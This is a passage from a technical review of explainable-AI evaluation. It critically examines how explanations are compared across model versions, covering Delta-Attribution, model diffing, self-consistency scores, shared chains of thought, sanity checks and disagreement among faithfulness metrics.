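The choice of explainer mattered even more. On a loan dataset with 23 features, Meyer and colleagues added a little noise to the training data and retrained the model. The top five features and their signs all stayed the same for only 1% of test inputs with plain gradients, 7% with LIME and 9% with a version of SHAP, but for 90% with SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the input, which smooths out local details that differ between models. Unlike weight decay, it makes the explanations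 more alike without making the models more alike, so its high score doesn't show that the two versions make predictions in the same way.

### Subtracting one attribution from another

Instead of scoring how alike two explanations are, one can try to explain the change itself. Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, do this by subtracting the old version's attributions from the new version's:

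Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x)

The Delta-Attribution is the new version's attribution minus the old version's. If version A is 2a + b and version B is a + 2b, the Delta-Attribution for the input (1, 1) is (1, 2) − (2, 1) = (−1, 1). The new version relies less on a and more on b, which a single similarity score would not show.

Hemmat and Fatemi calculate attributions by replacing one feature at a time with its average and recording how much the score for a class falls. They use the class that the new version predicts, for both versions. They then test the difference in several ways, including:

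- **Conservation error:** how far the entries of Δφ are from adding up to the change in output, on average.
- **Coupling:** the correlation, across inputs, between the total size of Δφ and the size of the change in output.
- **Rank overlap:** the Jaccard overlap between the two versions' top ten features.

In the example, the entries of Δφ add up to 0 and the output doesn't change, so the conservation error is 0. This doesn't prove that the attributions are right, because any method whose attributions add up to the output minus a common baseline has a conservation error of 0, even if it credits the wrong features. Attributions computed by replacing features one at a time may not add up to this total. If a model outputs a × b and both features equal 1, replacing either with 0 lowers the output by 1, so the attributions add up to 2 although the output is 1. A high conservation error can therefore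 indicate interactions between features.

Hemmat and Fatemi compared 45 pairs of versions across five model types and three small datasets. They highlight a coupling of 0.998 for a change of kernel, the function a support vector machine uses to compare inputs. The averages by model type were much lower, from 0.17 for gradient boosting to 0.81 for random forests.

They also report a conservation error of 0 and a rank overlap of 1 for five pairs with "cosmetic" changes, but in all five, the two versions were effectively the same model. Three pairs only changed how a nearest-neighbour model searches for neighbours. One compared two rules for how many features a random forest considers at each split, both of which give 3 on that dataset. The last compared two SVM settings that coincide when the data are standardised, as they were here. These pairs are useful for checking the code, but they don't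 show that the method can recognise a harmless change between models that really differ.

Some of the largest changes in attribution may reflect the scale of the output more than a change in what the model relies on. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the largest Delta-Attribution came from using 10 neighbours instead of 5. When all 5 neighbours agree, the estimated probability is 1 and the log-odds, which would be infinite, are capped at about 20.7, whereas the log-odds are 2.2 when 9 of 10 agree.

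Hemmat and Fatemi suggest treating an update as risky if Δφ is large but coupling is below 0.2. This makes sense for the models 2a + b and a + 2b on data where a and b are nearly equal, because the attributions change while the outputs barely do. If coupling is above 0.6 and accuracy improves, they recommend going ahead after a short manual check. However, coupling can also be high when a new version starts relying on postcode and changes its decisions accordingly, so someone still has to look at which features gained importance.

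### What comparing explanations leaves out

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that subtraction can show what changed but not why. An explanation of an update should start from a measured change in behaviour and show how the update produced it. They propose ten requirements in four groups:

| Group | Requirements |
|---|---|
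| Comparability | Both versions face the same test; the change is located in specific parts; it corresponds to the change in behaviour |
| Validity | The finding survives rewording and reruns; it is specific to this update |
| Actionability | Interventions confirm the cause; the finding suggests a practical remedy |
| Monitoring | Intermediate versions show when the change began; data and settings are on record; claims are clear and no stronger than the evidence |

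To illustrate this, they fine-tuned several language models on bad medical advice. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters recommended immediate care in 29.0% of urgent cases. Afterward, that share fell by an estimated 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval). They also trained a placebo, a copy fine-tuned in the same way on *correct* medical advice. Its rate didn't change significantly, so the fall wasn't just an effect of fine-tuning on medical text.

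For one prompt, integrated gradients showed "headache" as the most important word in the fine-tuned model. Subtracting the original model's attributions showed that "mild" had gained the most importance, and this held for three fine-tuning seeds. The fine-tuned model's attributions alone would not have revealed this change. But the comparison doesn't show that giving more weight to "mild" caused the bad advice, and Ciaperoni and colleagues call such evidence correlational.

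To look for a cause inside the network, they compared the two models' activations, which differed most in the third-to-last layer. They then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations in that layer with the original model's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. This raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 20.4). Doing the same in the third layer produced no significant recovery.

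This is stronger evidence than subtraction, but it doesn't show that the damage from fine-tuning occurred in the third-to-last layer. Replacing that layer's activations also undoes the effects of changes in all the layers before it. Replacing the third layer's activations leaves nearly all the fine-tuned layers in place, so one would expect little recovery no matter where the damage occurred. Repeating the test at every layer would show where recovery begins.

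Ciaperoni and colleagues also consider the objection that testing behaviour is enough. It often is when developers only need to decide whether to withdraw an update, and in this case the fall in recommendations would justify withdrawal. Their reply is more convincing for developers who want to keep the update and fix the fault. The researchers searched the fine-tuning data for examples whose training effect resembled the bad answer, and found one that dismissed possible heart-attack symptoms as anxiety or muscle strain. Developers could remove such examples and retrain to test whether they caused the fault.

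### Comparing the models' internals directly

Model diffing methods compare a model's internals before and after an update. One such method uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to learn a single set of features from both models' activations, which avoids having to match features from two separately trained SAEs. Each feature has a separate direction in each model. If its direction has almost zero length in one model, the feature probably belongs only to the other. But a crosscoder is a trained network, so its features may also depend on the seed. Ciaperoni and colleagues add that a difference in features may not be specific to the update, which is another reason to include a placebo.

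In their medical example, they instead trained one ordinary SAE on activations from both models. Of the 20 features that changed most, 8 became less active after fine-tuning. None of these 8 was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so someone studying only that model could easily have overlooked them.

An even simpler approach is to subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Their activations remain comparable because the fine-tuned model starts from the original. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both models on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. They then looked for the words that each average difference represented, and added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote. For a model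 fine-tuned on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and with the difference added, the model wrote about cakes when asked for a joke.

An AI agent given these results had to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. It identified the broad aim for 91% of them with five further questions to the models. An agent without the activation differences identified only 39%, even with 50 questions. The method can therefore explain an unknown update as a whole without its training data, but not why any particular output changed.

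The traces seem to be partly overfitting. When Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from three fine-tuned models, all three predicted the fine-tuning data less well, but two predicted ordinary web text better. Mixing in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data made the traces too weak for the agent to identify the aim reliably. Chat training left few or no traces, although it can change many edges in a circuit. Finding no trace is therefore weak evidence that an update changed nothing.

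This also limits what the medical example can show. Ciaperoni and colleagues used the same narrow kind of fine-tuning as some of the 33 models, and such updates are unusually easy to detect. An ordinary release trained on a mix of many kinds of data would test their requirements better.

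## When near-identical consistency scores hide weak explanations

An explainer could ignore both the model and the input and always return the same attributions, such as (5, 4, 3, 2, 1). Any two of its explanations would have a cosine similarity, rank correlation and top-k overlap of 1 across model sizes, versions, seeds and reruns, so its noise floor would be zero. No real explainer could score higher on cross-model consistency, yet these explanations would contain no information about any model.

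Real explainers can be partly constant. Suppose every explanation is the sum of a fixed list and a list that depends on the model. If the model-dependent lists of two versions are unrelated, the expected correlation between their explanations is roughly

r = F ÷ (F + M)

where F is the variance of the fixed list across features and M is the variance of the model-dependent one. If F is 19 times as large as M, the explanations correlate at 0.95 even though everything specific to the models differs. Attention weights may owe some of their high agreement between language models to a shared pattern of this kind, since they explained almost none of the variation in attributions.

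A quick check is to compare one model's explanations of different inputs, as Black and colleagues did. If those explanations are as similar as two versions' explanations of the same input, the agreement between versions means little. But an edge detector would pass this check because it produces a different map for every image, even though its maps don't depend on the model.

### Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same words?

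Scores for self-explanations can also hide weak explanations, because two models can get nearly the same score whether their explanations are good or bad.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of such scores. Its Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank (PSCB) covers more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations from two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The four sets contain 21,445 questions in total, so the 85,000 appears to count each question once for every combination of model and attribution method.

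For each question, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model chooses an answer.
2. The model sees the question and its answer again, and explains the choice five times, with random sampling so that the texts differ.
3. An attribution method measures how much each token of the prompt contributed to the probability of the answer. It does the same for each explanation, using the probability of the whole text.
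4. A similarity score compares the answer's attributions with those of each explanation.

A high score means the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the prompt. In one example, the 3B model answers "windy" to a question about sailing, mainly because of the words "sails" and "windy". Its best explanation, that wind fills the sails, has a Spearman correlation of 0.25 with the answer. The worst, which turns to calm seas, has a correlation of 0.08.

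Admoni and colleagues call this property self-consistency. They adapted the measure from Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), who argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that most tests of faithfulness for written explanations measure whether a model's outputs fit together. The score doesn't take into account what the explanation claims, so, like the word-insertion test, it can give credit to an explanation that calls an influential word irrelevant.

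Their main attribution method was LIME, with 500 altered copies of each prompt. They also used layer integrated gradients (LIG), a version of integrated gradients that they applied to the network's internal representation of each token. These are the averages for ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, with the worst, mean and best of the five explanations:

| Method and score | Llama 8B: worst, mean, best | Llama 3B: worst, mean, best |
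|---|---|---|
| LIME, cosine | 0.077, 0.082, 0.087 | 0.013, 0.017, 0.020 |
| LIME, Spearman | 0.051, 0.185, 0.318 | 0.098, 0.223, 0.346 |
| LIG, cosine | 0.014, 0.017, 0.020 | 0.018, 0.023, 0.027 |
| LIG, Spearman | 0.338, 0.417, 0.491 | 0.306, 0.387, 0.465 |

The 8B model's best and worst explanations have almost the same cosine similarity to the answer's attributions when LIME is used, but their Spearman correlations range from near zero to moderate. Admoni and colleagues conclude that Spearman is better at separating good explanations from bad ones.

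Which model size ranks as more self-consistent also depends on the explanation method and the score, much as the ranking of X-ray networks did. With LIME, the 8B model scores higher on cosine and the 3B model scores higher on Spearman. With LIG, both results reverse, so someone could pick a single result to support either model. The same pattern appears in both sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. On CODAH, another commonsense set, the 8B model leads on both scores with LIME, though only by 0.006 on Spearman.

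Neither score separates right answers from wrong ones. For the 8B model on ECQA, the average Spearman correlation was 0.186 when the answer was correct and 0.182 when it was wrong. An explanation can accurately describe the source of a mistake, so this similarity isn't a fault in itself. But a score that was mostly noise would give the same result.

### What a wide spread can prove

The case for Spearman rests largely on its wider spread across the five explanations. To see how much of that spread could be chance, suppose the explanations' rankings of m tokens had nothing to do with the answer's ranking. Each Spearman correlation would then vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(m − 1). The best and worst of five independent draws from a normal distribution are 2.33 standard deviations apart on average, so the expected gap is

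2.33 ÷ √(m − 1)

That is 0.37 for 40 tokens, 0.27 for 77 and 0.19 for 150. The measured gap for the 8B model on ECQA is 0.318 − 0.051 = 0.267. Admoni and colleagues don't say how many tokens they scored, but a prompt with a question, several options and instructions could easily fall in this range. Unrelated rankings could therefore produce a spread as wide as the measured one.

They couldn't produce the mean of 0.185, because the average over thousands of questions would be close to zero. So the answers and explanations depend on some of the same tokens. It is still unclear whether the differences among the five explanations mean anything.

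The gap was also stable with LIME, between 0.25 and 0.27 for both models on all four datasets. With LIG, which involves no random sampling, the gap was between 0.15 and 0.18, and the means were much higher. This would be consistent with LIME's sampling adding noise, which lowers correlations and spreads them out. The two methods differ in other ways too, so a more direct test would be to run LIME five times on a *single* explanation and measure the gap between the best and worst scores. If that gap were also about 0.27, the choice of explanation would hardly matter.

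The narrow range of the cosines is also a clue. Cosines between unrelated lists of 77 numbers would typically vary about as much as Spearman correlations do, so the highest and lowest of five should be about 0.27 apart, not 0.01. The range is more likely narrow because a few tokens have very large attributions in all five explanations. Admoni and colleagues attribute it to cosine's sensitivity to the scale of the attributions, but cosine ignores overall scale.

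A made-up example shows how this could happen. The word "choose" in the instructions matters greatly to anything the model writes afterwards, and the other four words matter a little:

| Token | Answer | Explanation P | Explanation Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| choose | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| wind | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| sails | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| boat | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| sea | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| *Cosine with answer* | | 0.19 | 0.18 |
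| *Spearman with answer* | | 0 | −1 |

Explanation P ranks the four content words exactly as the answer does, and Q reverses that order. Cosine barely changes because "choose" dominates both lists, while Spearman falls from 0 to −1. If the four small attributions are accurate, Spearman is clearly the better score here. If they are LIME noise, so is the fall in Spearman, and cosine is better because it barely changes. We can't tell which is true from the spread of the scores.

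### Can a model learn to score higher?

Admoni and colleagues have a stronger argument than the spread. They used the explanations with the highest and lowest Spearman scores as training pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in each pair and less likely to write the other. If the ranking were pure noise, training on it shouldn't raise scores on new questions.

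They did rise. These are the mean Spearman correlations with LIME:

| Model and dataset | Original model | Tuned model explains the original's answers | Tuned model answers and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ECQA | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| 3B, ECQA | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| 3B, ARC-Easy | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |

Accuracy changed by no more than 1.5%, and the improvement carried over to datasets not used in training. So the ranking contains something a model can learn, and the differences between explanations aren't all chance.

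But the gains are small, and the paper's percentages make them look larger. The worst explanations on ARC-Easy reportedly improved by 92.6% for the 8B model, but their correlation rose only from −0.019 to 0.018, and a percentage change from a negative number has no clear meaning. On ECQA, the 8B model's worst, mean and best scores all rose by between 0.02 and 0.03, and the gap between best and worst hardly changed. A similar experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B raised the worst and best scores by only 0.0004, while the median fell by 0.009.

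For the 3B model, most of the gain appears only when the tuned model also answers the questions. Tuning can raise the score by changing what the answers depend on, so they match the explanations better. That may be desirable in a new model, but it doesn't give users a better explanation of the model they already have.

It is also unclear what the models learned. Training on only the preferred explanations lowered the 8B model's mean score on ECQA from 0.182 to 0.107. Admoni and colleagues take this as evidence that a model needs the contrast between preferred and rejected explanations. The drop also suggests that high-scoring explanations have no obvious quality that a model can learn by imitation. Training on the same pairs with randomly assigned preferences would show how much of the gain comes from the scores.

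The best evidence on whether the ranking tracks quality comes from comparing attribution methods, because a good explanation should tend to score well with both LIME and LIG. On about 10,880 ECQA questions, the two methods ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top-three overlap was about 0.6. To the precision reported, this is no better than chance, although Admoni and colleagues call it moderate agreement. Two random rankings of five items would have the same first item 20% of the time and share 60% of their top three on average.

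The improvements didn't carry over between methods either. Models tuned with LIG scores showed no reliable gain when scored with LIME, and vice versa. Admoni and colleagues argue that each method captures a different kind of importance. They also argue that their models didn't just exploit quirks of the training method, because cosine similarity improved even though they trained on Spearman. The second argument is weak, since both measures compare the same two LIME lists. Anything that makes those lists more alike, including a quirk of LIME, can raise both.

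Human ratings can't settle the matter, because the three graduate students who rated 80 explanations found almost all of them plausible, whatever their scores. The average plausibility rating was 2.92 out of 3 before tuning and 2.88 after. The fake-review models that Zhao and Daumé trained also call for caution, since their consistency score rose far more than their faithfulness.

A higher Spearman score in PSCB is therefore evidence that an explanation fits its answer *according to LIME*. A team could use the score to compare two model versions with the same method and prompts, after measuring how much it varies between LIME runs. It doesn't yet show that the higher-scoring explanation is better.

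### Shared reasoning and shared mistakes

Models can also agree because they were given the same explanation. In *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took the chain of thought one model wrote for a problem, had another language model remove any sentence that stated the answer, and gave the rest to other models as if it were their own. They then checked how often pairs of models gave the same answer.

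The study used five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On MedCalc-Bench, where a model calculates a clinical value from a patient's notes, agreement between pairs of models rose from 25% to as much as 66% with a shared chain of thought. On the other test, where a model works out a rule from examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

Much of the extra agreement was on wrong answers. Two models can't both be right on more questions than the weaker one gets right, and average accuracy on MedCalc-Bench never exceeded 41%. With 66% agreement, at least 25% of all paired answers must therefore have matched and been wrong. The 25% figure relies on the benchmark's original answer key, which its makers later corrected. Pal and colleagues count this agreement as successful generalisation because they test whether an explanation leads different readers to the same conclusion, not whether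 the conclusion is true.

The accuracy figures show how strongly a borrowed chain can affect a model:

| Source of the chain | Nemotron 1.5B | OpenThinker 7B | GPT-OSS 20B | QwQ 32B | DAPO-Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

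All five models scored between 0.21 and 0.26 with OpenThinker's chain, compared with 0.14 to 0.43 with their own. The shared chain replaced most of the reasoning that differed between the models, so the similar scores don't show that size makes no difference to how they reason. In a calculation, a chain without its final answer may still leave only one sum to do, so agreement may show little more than that each model can do that sum.

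The 25% starting point should also be compared with how often a single model's answers match each other. When the same model answered once with its most likely chain and once with a randomly sampled one, the two answers matched only about 20% to 50% of the time. So some of the disagreement between models is no greater than the disagreement within a single model.

Pal and colleagues built the most consistent chains on MedCalc-Bench by having several models propose the next sentence and another model pick the one it found least surprising. A chain like this may be a clear guide to the problem, but it isn't a self-explanation by any of the models that contributed to it.

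Consistency and accuracy can also come apart between versions. Pal and colleagues trained two small models further on medical calculations, using reinforcement learning, and passed their chains to the five other models before and after:

| Source of the chain | Own accuracy | Accuracy of the five readers | Agreement among the readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.11 → 0.18 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.11 → 0.39 |
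| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 → 0.45 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.46 |

After training, the DeepSeek model's reasoning chains led other models to the same answer more than three times as often, but did not lead them to the correct answer any more often. A release note could truthfully call the new version's explanations far more consistent, and readers would probably take that as an improvement.

Human review may not catch the problem. Fifteen researchers in computing and healthcare rated chains from four sources, and their ratings rose more clearly with consistency than with accuracy. Four sources are too few to establish a trend, and the participants only rated the chains and did not use them to solve anything. Still, the result fits a simple explanation, which is that both people and models find smooth, conventional chains easy to follow, whether or not the chains are correct.

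### Randomising the weights

A control for weak explanations should break something the explanation ought to depend on and check whether the explanation changes. For feature attributions, one can replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and explain the same inputs again. If the attributions barely change, they can't depend much on what the model learned.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018. Hanxiao Tan, in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, summarises their finding that some methods' explanations are little affected even when the weights are heavily randomised. The constant explainer and an edge detector both fail the test.

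The test also gives consistency scores a reference point. Suppose the old and new versions' heat maps have an average correlation of 0.92. If the old version's maps correlate at only 0.10 with those of a randomised copy, the 0.92 mostly reflects something the two versions learned. If the correlation with the randomised copy is 0.90, then 0.92 is only a fifth of the way from that control score to perfect agreement ((0.92 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 0.2).

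A sound explainer can fail the test for reasons unrelated to the weights. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero in any network, since the pixel's value equals its baseline. Suppose a handwritten digit has 80 black pixels out of 100, and two networks give unrelated attributions to the other 20. If the pixels are ranked by absolute attribution, the 80 black pixels tie for last place in both lists, and the expected Spearman correlation is 0.98. If they are ranked by signed attribution, and positive and negative values are equally common, the expected correlation is about 0. Leaving out the black pixels removes the problem in either case. The same inflation would affect an ordinary comparison of two versions, so it is worth checking for before the new version arrives.

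Tan's own measure, sensitivity consistency, replaces the single drastic change with thousands of smaller ones. Tan hides random groups of pixels and records how much the model's confidence and the explanation each change. This gives two maps, one of the pixels that matter to the prediction and one of those that matter to the explanation, and the score is the rank correlation between them. A second version does the same with groups of weights. Tan also scores a randomly generated explanation for each image as a baseline.

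For one image of a digit, the prediction depended most on three of the 16 channels in the network's first layer. The guided backpropagation map was highly sensitive to the same three. A method that behaves like an edge detector can therefore still respond to early layers, where networks often detect edges. For this reason, it is best to report results for each layer separately.

The measure takes a lot of computation, with 5,000 masks per image for pixels and 10,000 per layer for weights, so Tan left out LIME and similar methods. It also gives the same score to a correct explainer and to one that computes the correct attributions but assigns them to the wrong pixels, using the same shuffled order every time. The shuffle doesn't change the rank correlation between the explainer's maps before and after masking.

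### Explaining an untrained language model

The same idea applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers often judge by how well a language model's label for each feature predicts where the feature will activate. If the features reveal what a model has learned, an SAE trained on a network with random weights should score much lower.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to randomly initialised language models and found that automated interpretability scores don't distinguish them from trained ones. One likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. Early in the network, the word "Paris" produces similar activations wherever it appears in the text, so an SAE can find a feature for it, and the label "the word Paris" will predict that feature's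 activations very well.

This result shows that a good label score is not enough, and that two model sizes with equal scores may have nothing in common beyond the words in their input. It doesn't show that SAE features from trained models are meaningless. A trained model may have features for abstract ideas such as sarcasm, which are harder to label accurately than single words. An average over all features would hide that advantage or even count it as a disadvantage. Scoring only the features that respond to many different words would be a fairer test.

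*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the explainer, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), instead of the model. It freezes parts of the SAE at random values and trains the rest. On a task where a classifier had to rely on five SAE features, these SAEs were only a few percent behind fully trained ones. Because partly random SAEs do almost as well, a high score on this task isn't strong evidence that a fully trained SAE has found the model's real units.

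Frozen features would have the same problem as the constant explainer. If a team used the same random decoder directions in the SAEs for two versions of a model, every feature would have a partner with a cosine of 1. The share of matched features would then be 100%, far more than Paulo and Belrose found between ordinary SAEs. A penalty or an initialisation that draws two SAEs towards the same directions could also inflate this share, though by less.

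### Adding junk features

Some developers might train a model to make its explanations agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) did this for pairs of explainers. During training, they penalized differences between two explainers' attributions as well as wrong predictions. On three datasets, this raised agreement on new inputs, including between explainers that the penalty didn't cover. They also examined the trade-off between agreement and predictive performance.

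Training might raise agreement by making the model closer to linear, since LIME and gradients agree on linear models. The model would then be easier to explain correctly. But training might also produce a model that both methods explain wrongly in the same way, and the agreement score would be just as high.

Junk features, which are columns of random numbers added to the data before training, help to tell these cases apart. An overfitted model may use them, so the evaluator first checks whether shuffling these columns changes the trained model's outputs. If the outputs stay the same, a faithful explanation should rank the junk features near the bottom. With 10 real features and 5 junk ones, a random ranking would put at least one junk feature in the top five 92% of the time, so a much lower rate shows that the explanations contain some information.

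An explainer can still pass the test if it ranks every junk feature last but puts the real features in the wrong order. The constant explainer can also pass if its fixed list happens to give the junk columns low values. To prevent this, the junk columns should go in different positions each time the model is trained.

Each control misses some weak explainers:

| Weak explainer | Comparing different inputs | Randomising the weights | Adding junk features |
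|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the same list | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it if the junk columns change position |
| Detects edges in the image | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it if the junk has sharp edges |
| Gives correct attributions to the wrong features | Misses it | Misses it | Usually detects it |

All of these need only the old version, its data and its training script, so a team can run them before the new version exists.

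## Why it is hard to verify that an explanation is right

An explainer can pass every control in the previous section and still be wrong. Confirming that an explanation is right would require comparing it with the true one, which nobody has for a trained network. Developers have all of the network's numbers and can rerun any calculation, but those numbers are what the explanation is meant to explain. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a ground truth would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning.

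Researchers measure proxies for faithfulness, and each proxy has its own assumptions. Bove and colleagues argue that developers should check an explanation's faithfulness before its other properties, but they concede that faithfulness remains hard to define and evaluate. They also treat methods with a closed formula, such as gradients, as faithful by design. A formula guarantees that the method computes the quantity it defines, but that quantity may not answer the user's question.

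### Deleting the top inputs

Deletion tests such as comprehensiveness remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when *only* those features remain, so a small fall is a good result.

Both tests give the model inputs unlike any it saw in training, such as sentences with missing words. In the earlier forecasting model, the Celsius feed (x₁) and Fahrenheit feed (x₂) are always equal in real data. Version A outputs x₁. Suppose a version C outputs x₁ + 3(x₁ − x₂)², which gives the same forecasts because the second term is always zero in real data. When both feeds read 1, setting x₁ to 0 lowers A's output from 1 to 0 but raises C's from 1 to 3. This result shows what C does when the feeds disagree, which would interest an engineer who expects a feed to fail, but it is a poor guide to how C makes its forecasts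 while both feeds work.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester replaces the top-ranked features throughout the training and test data, trains a new model on the altered data and records how far accuracy falls. The new model was trained on such inputs, so they are no longer unfamiliar, but it is a different model from the one being explained. If the tester removes x₁, the retrained model can learn to use x₂ and forecast just as well. By this test x₁ looks unimportant, although version A can't make a forecast without it.

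ROAR is useful for finding features with information that the rest of the data lacks, but much less useful for comparing two versions trained on the same data. Version A relies on x₁ and version B on x₂, but removing x₁ or x₂ and retraining does not reduce accuracy, so ROAR would give the attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score for both versions.

### Predicting the change in output

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the attributions as predictions. Let φ be the list of attributions and I the amounts by which a tester lowers each feature. Then

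infidelity = average over I of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The first term is the fall in output that the attributions predict, and the bracket is the fall that the tester observes. A score of 0 is perfect. For version A with both feeds at 1:

| Change | Observed fall | Predicted by (1, 0) | Predicted by (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower x₁ by 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Lower x₂ by 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Lower both by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

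If the tester lowers one feed at a time, infidelity is 0 for the correct attribution (1, 0) and 0.25 for (½, ½). In real data, the feeds only change together. If the tester keeps the inputs realistic by always lowering both, each attribution scores 0 and the test cannot detect the error. Features are rarely identical in practice, but strongly correlated ones create a milder form of the same trade-off.

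### Comparing heat maps with human masks

A tester can avoid altering inputs by comparing a heat map with the region a person marked as relevant. This measures plausibility, which can improve a lot while the model's behaviour barely changes. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually matched the type of clothing. They then trained networks with a penalty for attributions that didn't match the outline of the clothing.

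The penalties raised the score for attribution inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures that showed only the clothing raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. Neither approach reliably improved scores on perturbation tests of faithfulness. A new version's heat maps could therefore match expert masks far better even though the model still relies on the shortcut.

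### Three tests, three winners

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, constructed a case in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each favour a different explanation of the same output. The model has four features that are either present or absent, and it outputs 20 when all are present. Deleting features 1 to 4 individually lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The best score in each column is in bold:

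| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

All nine scores are correct, but each metric favours a different explanation. Infidelity favours the first because it uses only single deletions here, and the first explanation matches their effects exactly. But features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. Deleting one of them lowers the output by 2 or 1, while deleting both lowers it by 19, so comprehensiveness favours the third explanation. Sufficiency favours the second because, of the three pairs, features 2 and 3 preserve the most output on their own.

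Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight criteria for judging explanations and found that they differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that only a definite claim can be accurate, and that a list of attributions doesn't specify one. The list might mean that the output depends on the top features, that those features are enough to produce it, or that the output would change by the stated amounts. The claim to test has to be chosen based on how the explanation will be used.

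US lenders must tell people they refuse credit the principal reasons for the refusal. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender had recorded the credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

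Ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting just one changes nothing, so both would be ranked as having no effect.

This account is convincing for tests that measure different quantities, but it doesn't explain every disagreement. Two testers may test the same claim but replace deleted words differently, and some of the resulting difference is then measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement can either change the quantity being measured or introduce error in measuring the same one.

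### How often metrics disagree in practice

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called LATEC to measure such disagreement. It applies 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics to images, 3D scans and point clouds, in 7,560 combinations. The metrics cover faithfulness, robustness (mostly stability under input changes) and complexity (intended to capture how concise an explanation is).

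For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics for one criterion ranked it more consistently than random ranks would. On images, the metrics passed this test in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP and two related methods, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including occlusion (covering parts of the image). Random ranks would pass 10% of the time at the threshold used. A failure doesn't prove that the ranks are random, since a test on 3 to 11 metrics can easily miss moderate agreement. But someone who reports one or two metrics can often influence which method wins. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, similarly concludes that no single metric is sufficient across tasks.

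LATEC also gives reason not to assume that consistent explanations are faithful. SmoothGrad kept its top features far better than other methods did when Meyer and colleagues retrained a model, but adding SmoothGrad did not substantially improve faithfulness in LATEC.

### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Better metrics can't help if an attribution lacks the information the user wants. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen with any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

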